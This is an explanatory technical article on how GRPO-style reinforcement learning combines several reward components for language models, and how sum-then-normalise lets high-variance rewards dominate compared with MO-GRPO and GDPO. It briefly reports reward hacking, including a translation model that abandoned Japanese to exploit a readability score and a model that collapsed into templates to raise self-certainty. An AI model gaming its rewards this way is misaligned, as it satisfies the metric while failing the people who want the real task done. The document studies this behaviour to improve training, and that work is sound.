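# Combining several rewards in reinforcement learning of language models: normalisation, changing variance and response length

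## What rewards are combined, and how do they become an update?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a system's actions are scored and the system is changed to make high-scoring actions more frequent. Developers of large language models apply it late in training. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text over a very large corpus, which is called pretraining, and is then usually fine-tuned on example answers. Reinforcement learning follows, using text that the model has produced. The score is called the reward, and many training runs use several at once. For example, a response to a maths problem may receive one reward for a right answer and another for keeping to a layout or staying short.

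These separate scores are the reward components. The algorithm needs one number per response, so the designer must choose how to scale and combine them. The choice matters because components with a large variance can dominate a sum even when the designer gave the others substantial weight, as *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into programs, points out.

### From a prompt to a policy-gradient step

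A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one of them. In reinforcement learning the model is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus everything generated so far, and the action as the next token. In its formulation, the episode ends at an end-of-text marker or when the token budget runs out.

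One round of training takes a prompt from a dataset, samples a response from the policy, scores it, and converts the score into an advantage, a signed number that determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, and how strongly. The conversion subtracts an estimate of the reward the model would usually get, because a reward carries little information alone. For example, a reward of 0.6 is poor on an easy prompt where the model usually gets 0.9, but very good on a hard one where it usually gets 0.1.

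The advantage then enters the policy gradient, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define as an average over the sampled tokens:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat A_n\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the sampled batch, $a_n$ is the $n$-th token, and $s_n$ is the text before it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $a_n$ more probable after $s_n$. Multiplying it by the advantage $\hat A_n$ sets the size of the step, which is larger when the advantage has a larger magnitude, and reverses the direction if the advantage is negative. In this formula the reward components affect the model only through $\hat A_n$, so training cannot use any distinction between responses that the algorithm loses when it computes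 the advantage.

### The kinds of reward component

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) divides the field by where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the response against a known answer or a test suite. Many training runs now combine both kinds of reward.

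Rule-based checks are the simplest component. For a maths problem, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI's account of its reasoning model, describes a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The model is also given a format reward for enclosing its reasoning in the designated tags. Rules can give partial rewards too. To stop the model from mixing Chinese and English, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance in the company's ablation, a small example of two reward components conflicting.

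When no program can check the answer, developers use a learned reward model. The reward model in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small text encoder to output four scores, for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, each between 0 and 1. A learned reward model is an approximation, so a policy can find responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks for this reason. In the final training stage of R1, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

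A developer can also prompt a general-purpose model to act as a judge, often with a rubric that lists criteria to mark one by one. *APE* (2026), on rewriting prompts for image generators, uses a vision-language model to score separate test points and treats the scores as separate reward components. DeepSeek instead trained its helpfulness reward model on a judge's verdicts. Its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of responses four times, in random order to cancel any preference for the first or second position, and DeepSeek averaged the results.

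Length rewards depend on the number of tokens in the response. The simplest gives 1 to any response under a limit, say 4,000 tokens, and 0 to the rest. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) train models on maths with a reward for accuracy and a similar length constraint.

The KL penalty differs from all of these because it does not measure quality. It measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The InstructGPT team added it to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model, whose judgements become unreliable on text unlike anything in its training data. In the form that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives, each token contributes

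$$-\beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the current token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ a coefficient. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25. The difference of logarithms is about 0.69, and with the coefficient of 0.05 from that paper the penalty is about 0.035. The ordinary reward arrives only at the last token, while this one accrues all along the response.

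Some runs omit the KL penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues drop it for reasoning tasks, arguing that a rule-based check stays accurate however far the policy drifts. Dropping it also saves the memory a reference model would occupy. Li and colleagues left it out too, although their reward was learned, and relied on checking the outputs for signs of drift.

### Adding the components together

The usual way to combine components is a weighted sum. If response $i$ earns scores $r_{1,i}, \dots, r_{K,i}$ on $K$ components, its total reward is

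$$R_i = w_1 r_{1,i} + w_2 r_{2,i} + \dots + w_K r_{K,i},$$

where each weight $w_k$ records how much the designer cares about component $k$. Plain addition, with every weight at 1, is common. Li and colleagues add their four scores in this way, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives accuracy and format the same weight. Equal weights do not guarantee components of equal size, however. In the tool-calling experiments of Liu and colleagues in *GDPO*, where a model learns to call outside software, the format reward is either 0 or 1 while the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3.

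Four statistical terms recur below. The mean of a set of scores is their average. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The standard deviation is in the same units as the scores and can be read as a typical distance from the mean. If four responses earn 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4, the squared distances are 4, 0, 0 and 4, the variance is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. Correlation describes how two sets of scores vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive when responses that score high on one component tend to score high on the other, negative when they tend to score low on the other, and near 0 when there is no straight-line tendency.

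Standardising a set of scores means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The four scores above become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 20, 40, 40 and 60 would give the same result, because standardising removes any common scale. A designer can therefore either add or average the components before this step without changing the result, since only the size of the components relative to one another affects it.

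To calculate the standard deviation, Li and colleagues divide the summed squares by the number of responses, $G$, whereas the worked figures in *GDPO* imply division by $G-1$. For two responses scoring 0 and 1, dividing by $G$ gives standardised values of −1 and 1, and dividing by $G-1$ gives −0.71 and 0.71. The choice doesn't change the order of the responses or the proportions between their standardised values. The worked example below divides by $G$.

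### PPO and GRPO

Schulman and colleagues' Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates the ordinary reward with a second network, the value model, which reads the text so far and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage reflects how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted. PPO takes a lot of memory, and Wang and colleagues count four models loaded at once when it trains on human feedback: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Prediction is also hard when the only reward comes at the end of a long chain of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this final reward is barely predictable from a half-finished response, because the response may still reverse itself.

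*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ responses, and the group supplies its own standard of comparison:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma_R$ their standard deviation. The advantage of a response is therefore its reward standardised within its group. In the basic version, every token of the response receives the same advantage, so good and bad passages get equal credit. For each question, DeepSeekMath drew a group of 64 responses, DeepSeek-R1 drew 16, and Li and colleagues mostly drew 4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more responses per prompt than PPO, because it judges each response's score only against the others in its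 group.

The main reason to choose GRPO over PPO is that it needs less compute; the evidence that it gives better results is weaker. On a set of competition maths problems, DeepSeek found PPO considerably worse than GRPO when one setting in PPO's advantage estimate was left at its default value, but nearly as good once the team tuned it. The comparison covers only one task and comes from the company that devised GRPO.

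The full GRPO objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, starts from a contribution for each token:

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}.$$

The algorithm adds up the contributions within a response and divides by the response's length, which gives $L_i$. It then averages over the group and over prompts:

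$$L_i=\frac{\ell_{i,1}+\dots+\ell_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|},\qquad \mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $q$ and over the groups of responses that the policy samples for them.
- $o_i$ is the $i$-th response in the group, $|o_i|$ its length in tokens, and $o_{i,t}$ its $t$-th token.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of that token under the current policy, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$. Both policies see the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response, $o_{i,<t}$.
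- $\hat A_i$ is the group-relative advantage above.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the clip, which replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit.
- $\beta$ is the KL coefficient and $D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence at that token.

Sampling responses takes a lot of compute, so an algorithm may take several optimisation steps on the same ones. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that generated them. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ corrects for this, and the clip removes the incentive to push the ratio too far. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token's ratio has reached 1.5, an advantage of 1 makes the two terms inside the minimum 1.5 and 1.2. The objective takes 1.2, which no longer changes with the ratio, so this term stops pushing the token's probability up. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2.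 The objective takes −1.5, which still changes with the ratio, so this term keeps pushing the token's probability down.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty, partly because one task scored very low. Language-model training has since moved away from that setting. DeepSeek-R1 used $\varepsilon = 10$ in its first stage, which puts the limits at −9 and 11. Only the upper limit can apply, because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. DeepSeekMath took a single step per batch of samples, so the ratio was 1 and the clip did nothing.

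GRPO also moves the KL penalty. PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward at each token, so it passes into the advantage along with everything else. The GRPO objective subtracts it separately, using

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

with both probabilities taken at the same token. For the earlier token, with 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference, this comes to about 0.19. It is zero when the two models agree and never negative. Since the penalty stays outside $\hat A_i$, the standardisation within the group does not rescale it, and $\beta$ keeps the value that the designer chose. The weights $w_k$ have no such protection. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests a further difference: a penalty that accumulates token by token inside the reward, as in PPO, may discourage long responses.

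The factor $1/|o_i|$ averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group, and this division affects how long responses become. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* includes the factor, while the one printed in *DeepSeek-R1* omits it and uses one ratio for the whole response.

### A group of four responses

Suppose a model answers one maths problem four times, and the designer wants answers that are correct and short. One rule gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another scores brevity out of ten, with higher scores for shorter responses. Both rewards have a weight of 1.

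| Response | Description | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct and long | 1 | 2 |
| B | correct and short | 1 | 8 |
| C | wrong and short | 0 | 9 |
| D | wrong and long | 0 | 1 |

Any designer with these two aims would rank B first and D last. A and C are harder to rank. Someone who wants a model that solves maths problems would prefer a long correct answer (A) to a short wrong one (C), and would expect training to make A more likely and C less likely.

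## Why does one reward dominate the others?

Most GRPO training with several rewards adds them together and then standardises the total within each group of responses (sum-then-normalise). As a result, when the weights are equal, the reward whose scores vary most within a group has the most influence on the update. A reward that matters more to the designer but varies less can have almost no effect.

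### How spread becomes influence

Let $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of component $k$ within a group, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ those of the total reward. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, so a response's distance from the average total splits into one part per component:

$$R_i-\bar R=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k).$$

Each bracket equals $\sigma_k z_{k,i}$, where $z_{k,i}=(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)/\sigma_k$ is the standardised score. GRPO then divides by $\sigma_R$, which gives

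$$\hat A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\,z_{k,i}.$$

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The fraction is the component's effective weight. The standardised scores all have the same spread, so the effective weights measure how much each component contributes to the advantage. The designer chooses $w_k$, but $\sigma_k$ depends on the reward's units and on how much the responses in the group differ.

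Adding a constant to a reward has no effect, because the constant shifts the mean by the same amount and cancels when the mean is subtracted. A correctness reward of 100 for a right answer and 99 for a wrong one acts exactly like a reward of 1 and 0, even though its values are far larger than a brevity score out of ten. But multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten, which has the same effect as making its weight ten times larger.

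All the components share the denominator $\sigma_R$, so raising one weight usually lowers the effective weights of the others. If one component supplies nearly all the spread, $\sigma_R$ is close to $w_k\sigma_k$ and that component's effective weight is close to 1 whatever the value of $w_k$. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this happening in language-model agents that received an extra reward at each step. The extra reward dominated the advantage even though its contribution to the total was bounded. Varying its coefficient over a tenfold range gave advantages of about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, with no trend, and training collapsed each time.

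A very small weight can also have the effect of a large one. In a simulated grid world, Girgis and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal for a reward of 1 while avoiding lava tiles, each of which carried a penalty of 1. They fixed the weight on the lava penalty at values between 0 and 1. With sum-then-normalise, a weight of 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum, whereas standardising each component separately gave more gradual control. The formula suggests one reason. When every episode in a group reaches the goal, or none does, the goal reward has no spread. If nothing else varies, the lava penalty then makes up the whole advantage, however small its weight.

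### The four responses with equal weights

In the group of four responses to a maths problem, the standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 3.54 for brevity. The totals have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 3.57.

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Total | Advantage | Advantage if brevity is scored out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, long) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.70 | 0.33 |
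| B (correct, short) | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| C (wrong, short) | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.98 | −0.16 |
| D (wrong, long) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.26 | −1.47 |

The designer gave both rewards a weight of 1, but the effective weights are 0.14 for correctness and 0.99 for brevity. Response A has standardised scores of 1 for correctness and −0.85 for brevity, so its advantage is 0.14 × 1 − 0.99 × 0.85, or about −0.70. Training on this group would make the correct long answer less likely. It would also encourage the wrong short answer as strongly as the correct short one.

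In the last column, the designer scores brevity out of 1 instead of 10. The responses and aims are the same, but the correct long answer now has a positive advantage and the wrong short one a negative advantage. A ranks above C when the weight on the original brevity score is below 1/7, because C is 7 points ahead on brevity and 1 point behind on correctness. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that when each of two responses is better on one component, some rescaling of the components reverses their order.

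In this example, a designer could avoid the problem by setting the brevity weight by hand. Brevity scores differ by at most 10, so with any brevity weight below 1/10, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. This calculation only works when the rewards have known limits, which a learned reward model may not have.

### When components rise and fall together

The effective weight describes a component's direct contribution, but components can also affect the advantage through one another. Ichihara and colleagues therefore look at the correlation between each component and the advantage. Their Theorem 1 covers plain addition, with a group size that tends to infinity:

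$$\text{Corr}(r_k,\hat A)=\frac{\sigma_k^2+X_k}{\sigma_k\,\sigma_R},\qquad X_k=\sum_{j\neq k}\text{Cov}(r_k,r_j).$$

Subtracting the mean and dividing by $\sigma_R$ do not affect a correlation, so $r_k$ has the same correlation with the advantage as with the total reward. The covariance of $r_k$ with the total is its variance, $\sigma_k^2$, plus the sum of its covariances with the other components, $X_k$. Each of those covariances is the correlation between the two components multiplied by both standard deviations. In a real group, the variances and covariances come from a handful of responses, so the correlation between $r_k$ and the advantage changes from one group to the next.

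If $X_k$ is zero, the expression reduces to the effective weight, $\sigma_k/\sigma_R$. Ichihara and colleagues simulate two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, whose correlations with the advantage are therefore 0.20 and 0.98. Correctness and brevity also have zero covariance in the four-response group, so their correlations are 0.14 and 0.99. The paper describes the theorem in words as a ratio of standard deviations, which is accurate only when the covariances are zero or cancel out.

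Positive covariance can make a low-variance reward appear much more influential. Suppose correctness and brevity kept their standard deviations but had a correlation of 0.5, because the model's short answers were more often right. The correlation between correctness and the advantage would rise from 0.14 to 0.60. If the two rewards had a correlation of −0.5 instead, this figure would be −0.38, and training would on balance favour wrong answers despite the positive weight on correctness. The effective weight of correctness barely changes in either case (0.13 and 0.15). The correlation with the advantage changes because correct answers tend to receive more of the much larger brevity reward in the first case and less of it in the second.

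Standardising each reward doesn't remove this interaction. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards still raise each other's covariance with the summed advantage.

Covariance also affects the size of the update. The total variance $\sigma_R^2$ is the sum of the components' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) observes that, for a given distance from the group's mean, positive covariances therefore make the advantage smaller and negative ones make it larger. This scales every advantage in the group by the same factor, so their ratios don't change.

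A reward on a large scale can dominate this adjustment too. In a four-response example from Hu and colleagues, the third of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total variance. Its covariance with the first reward is 0.173, slightly more than the 0.171 between the first and second rewards. But its correlation with the first reward is only 0.11, compared with 0.98 between the first and second.

### A bandit with three levels of noise

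Ichihara and colleagues tested these predictions on a 50-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among 50 actions with random payoffs. They compared GRPO with two variants. Their own method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward before adding them together. Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

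Each arm had a fixed average payoff, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The three rewards were that average plus noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. A tenth of the first reward was also subtracted from the second to make the two negatively correlated. The learner drew eight samples per update, and the experiment ran for 5,000 steps with five random seeds. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO learned all three and found a better policy sooner.

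On average, all three rewards in this experiment rank the arms in the same order. The noise in the first reward is ten times the typical difference between arms, while the noise in the third is only a tenth of that difference, so the third identifies good arms almost perfectly. Sum-then-normalise gives the noisiest reward the most influence. The bandit is therefore evidence that a large variance can obscure useful information, but it is weaker evidence about competing goals.

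### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

The machine-translation experiments used two rewards that can conflict: BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and jReadability, which estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters on English–Japanese data from the 2021 to 2023 editions of WMT, an annual translation competition, and tested them on the 2024 edition. Across the test texts, readability had standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.23, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 for BLEURT, so GRPO should favour readability.

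GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the original model's, to provide a measure that neither reward could directly influence. A win rate of 50% means no preference.

| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
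| Qwen | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT in all three models. The effect was most extreme in Llama, which avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters at all. One of its translations was just a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. But one reward can dominate without ruining the output. In the other two models, the judge still preferred GRPO's translations to the originals, narrowly for Qwen and clearly for Sarashina.

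The effect grew with the number of responses per group. Increasing the group from two to six responses raised GRPO's readability score for Sarashina from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered its BLEURT score from 0.67 to 0.64. MO-GRPO's scores barely changed. The problem was milder in larger models. GRPO lowered BLEURT from 0.59 to 0.57 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and did not lower it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

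English–Chinese translation failed in a similar way with a different readability measure, TRank. The original Llama model gave non-Chinese output for 14.7% of the test sentences. This rose to 68.7% after GRPO and 70.7% after Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% after MO-GRPO. The win rates assigned by the judge were 33.2% for GRPO, 28.3% for Dr. GRPO and 71.7% for MO-GRPO.

Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability reward. This cut non-Chinese output to 1.2% for both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and raised their win rates to 71.5% and 69.6%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Most of the damage therefore occurred only when the readability score had a loophole and the normalisation let that score outweigh accuracy. All the win rates come from a single automatic judge, with no human evaluation.

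### Why removing the division does not restore the balance

Dividing by the standard deviation does not cause the dominance, although Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, did better than GRPO in the Japanese experiments. Without the division, each component contributes $w_k\sigma_k z_{k,i}$ to the advantage, so the proportions between components are exactly those of GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the correlations in Theorem 1 are also the same.

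The division gives every prompt's group of responses the same spread of advantages, so a prompt whose responses all earn nearly the same reward counts for more than it would otherwise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a noisy learned model, but had little effect on maths problems with a right-or-wrong reward.

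Dr. GRPO got better Japanese results, probably because it trained less aggressively. Both rewards had standard deviations well below 1, so not dividing by them made the advantages several times smaller, and the scores stayed closer to those of the original models. TRank has a standard deviation of 1 or more in most types of text, and with TRank as the reward, Dr. GRPO made Llama produce non-Chinese output as often as GRPO did.

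The tool-calling experiments of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Over five runs, GRPO without division by the standard deviation matched their own method on the correctness reward but failed to converge on the format reward, which has a much narrower range. They attribute GRPO's weakness to a different cause, the loss of distinctions between different combinations of rewards, but the two explanations are compatible.

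### Measuring the imbalance in the gradient

The evidence for dominance so far comes from final scores. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured dominance during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths without reference answers, using two rewards derived from the model's own output. One combined the share of sampled responses that agreed on a final answer with a small format reward. The other was self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence in its token predictions.

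At each training step, they split the loss into one part per reward and calculated how strongly each part pushed on the tokens' log-probabilities. Under sum-then-normalise, the push from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times larger than the push from answer agreement throughout training. When they standardised each reward separately, the two pushes were similar in size.

The imbalance lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the sum-then-normalise model peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5% by step 280. The model with separate standardisation peaked at 73.0% and was still at 67.2% at that step. The decline makes sense because the dominant reward was self-certainty, which a model can raise without solving anything. In a separate run with self-certainty as the only reward, responses shrank to templates of about 100 tokens. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact gap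 in accuracy is uncertain, but the tenfold difference in gradient size lasted throughout training and is unlikely to be chance.

### Scale, difficulty and conflict

One reward may improve at the expense of another because it has a larger scale, because it is easier to earn, or because the two goals are incompatible. The training curves can look the same in all three cases, but rescaling the rewards only corrects a difference in scale.

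The Japanese experiments suggest that one reward dominates because of its scale. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used these fixed values throughout training. Neither reward was neglected, so a reasonable scale seems to have been enough. When they trained Sarashina on BLEURT alone, it reached 0.70. MO-GRPO reached 0.69 while also improving readability, so better readability did not require GRPO's drop to 0.62.

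Rewards differ in difficulty, meaning how easily the model can increase them. For example, it can meet a length limit by stopping earlier on every prompt, whereas solving more maths problems takes new skill. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights. Unequal units cannot explain this, because their method standardises the components before applying the weights. They suggest giving the easier reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold (a conditioned reward).

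Difficulty can also affect spread, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse. A reward of 0 or 1 that the model earns with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time but only 0.22 when it succeeds 5% of the time. Under sum-then-normalise, a correctness reward therefore tends to have less influence on problems the model rarely solves.

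Rewards can still conflict when they have equal scales and are equally easy to earn. Ichihara and colleagues deliberately created a conflict in an instruction-following task by combining a learned reward model that tends to favour long answers with a length reward that was highest within 10% of a reference answer's length. GRPO raised Qwen's score from the reward model from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. Dr. GRPO moved both further in the same directions, to 6.24 and 0.34. MO-GRPO left both close to their starting values, at 5.51 and 0.44. Results for Llama followed the same pattern.

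The team thinks it is best to stay near the original model when both rewards matter and oppose each other. This judgement depends on priorities, and a designer who cared mainly about the reward model's score could reasonably prefer the GRPO result. Giving the rewards equal influence kept training from sacrificing either one, but it also meant training achieved very little.

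## What changes when each reward is normalised separately?

Standardising each reward within the group before adding the results (normalise-then-sum) removes the differences in scale that let one reward dominate. The designer's weights then set the balance between the rewards, whatever their units. Standardising also changes how much one prompt counts relative to another, and the designer doesn't always want equal influence.

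Two published algorithms normalise each reward separately. Ichihara and colleagues introduced MO-GRPO in September 2025, and it did better than GRPO in their bandit and translation experiments. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) in January 2026 and presented it at ICML later that year.

### The two algorithms step by step

Both algorithms sample a group of responses for each prompt and score every response on every component, exactly as GRPO does. GDPO then calculates the advantages in four steps:

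1. Standardise each component within the group, which gives the score $z_{k,i}$ of response $i$ on component $k$.
2. Multiply each standardised score by the component's weight $w_k$.
3. Add the results for each response.
4. Standardise these sums over all the responses in the training batch.

In symbols, with $B$ for the batch,

$$S_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,z_{k,i},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{S_i-\text{mean}_B(S)}{\text{std}_B(S)}.$$

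MO-GRPO gives every component a weight of 1 and stops after the third step, so its advantage is simply $S_i$.

The fourth step normalises the advantages across the batch. Standardised scores average zero within each group, so their sums do too, and the batch mean is already zero. Subtracting it therefore changes nothing, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales every advantage in the batch by the same number. This leaves the order of the responses and the balance between components unchanged.

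Liu and colleagues use this division to keep the advantages in a stable range as the number of rewards grows. If $K$ rewards are uncorrelated and have weights of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K}$, which is 1.4 for two rewards and 3 for nine. Without the division, adding rewards would make the updates larger. In their tests, runs without batch normalisation occasionally failed to converge.

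Dividing by the batch's standard deviation preserves differences between groups in the spread of advantages. A prompt where the same responses score higher on several rewards therefore produces larger advantages than one where responses that score high on one reward score low on another. Standardising a second time within each group would instead give every prompt the same spread, as in GRPO.

### Why the weight comes after the standardisation

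A designer who multiplies a reward by a weight before standardising it achieves nothing, because the weight cancels:

$$\frac{w_k r_{k,i}-w_k\bar r_k}{w_k\sigma_k}=\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}=z_{k,i}\qquad (w_k>0).$$

Liu and colleagues' published code therefore applies the weights to the standardised scores. GDPO's effective weights are $w_k/\text{std}_B(S)$, so their ratios are the ones the designer chose. Doubling every weight has no effect, because $\text{std}_B(S)$ doubles too.

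The code adds 0.0001 to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a reward that does not vary within a group contributes nothing there. The addition also makes the cancellation inexact for rewards on a very small scale. For example, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.0001 would have half its proper influence.

### How equal is the influence?

Ichihara and colleagues measure a component's influence by its correlation with the advantage, as they did for GRPO. Let $\rho_{kj}$ be the correlation between components $k$ and $j$. Their Theorem 2 gives, for MO-GRPO,

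$$\text{Corr}(r_k,\hat A)=\frac{1+Z_k}{\sqrt{K+Y}},\qquad Z_k=\sum_{j\neq k}\rho_{kj},\qquad Y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}Z_k.$$

The proof uses the fact that each standardised component has a variance of 1. Its covariance with the sum is therefore 1 plus its correlations with the other components, which is the numerator. The variance of the sum is $K$ plus twice the correlation of each pair, and its square root is the denominator. The standard deviations of the original rewards don't appear in either.

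The theorem assumes an infinitely large group. In a finite group, the same expression holds with correlations computed from that group's own responses, so the result varies between groups.

If the components are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage. In the simulation with standard deviations of 1 and 5, GRPO gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, while MO-GRPO gives 0.71 for both. With exactly two components, both have equal influence even if they are correlated, because the formula reduces to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ for each. If correctness and brevity had a correlation of −0.5, each would have a correlation of 0.5 with the advantage. Under GRPO, correctness had a correlation of −0.38 with the advantage in that case, so separate standardisation prevents training from favouring wrong answers on average.

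With three or more rewards, influence can still be very unequal. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of −0.6 with both brevity and simple wording, which have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. The correlation with the advantage is then 0.6 for brevity and for simple wording, but −0.2 for accuracy. Training would on average favour less accurate responses, although all three rewards have the same weight. Ichihara and colleagues' claim that all rewards contribute evenly is therefore exact for two rewards, or for any number of uncorrelated ones, but not in general.

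Their Proposition 1 shows that MO-GRPO ranks the responses in the same order if a designer replaces any reward $r_k$ with $a_k r_k+b_k$, where $a_k$ is positive. The advantages themselves also stay the same, because standardising removes both constants. Proposition 2 shows that GRPO and Dr. GRPO lack this invariance to rescaling. The invariance is most useful for learned reward models, whose scores often have no natural unit and may have different ranges on different prompts.

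The invariance holds only for this kind of linear rescaling. Squaring a set of positive scores keeps their order but changes the relative distances between them, so it can change which response has the higher combined advantage.

### The four responses with equal influence

In the group of four responses to a maths problem, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and brevity one of 3.54. Standardising them separately, with both weights at 1 and before any batch normalisation, gives the following advantages:

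| Response | Standardised correctness | Standardised brevity | Normalise-then-sum | Sum-then-normalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, long) | 1.00 | −0.85 | 0.15 | −0.70 |
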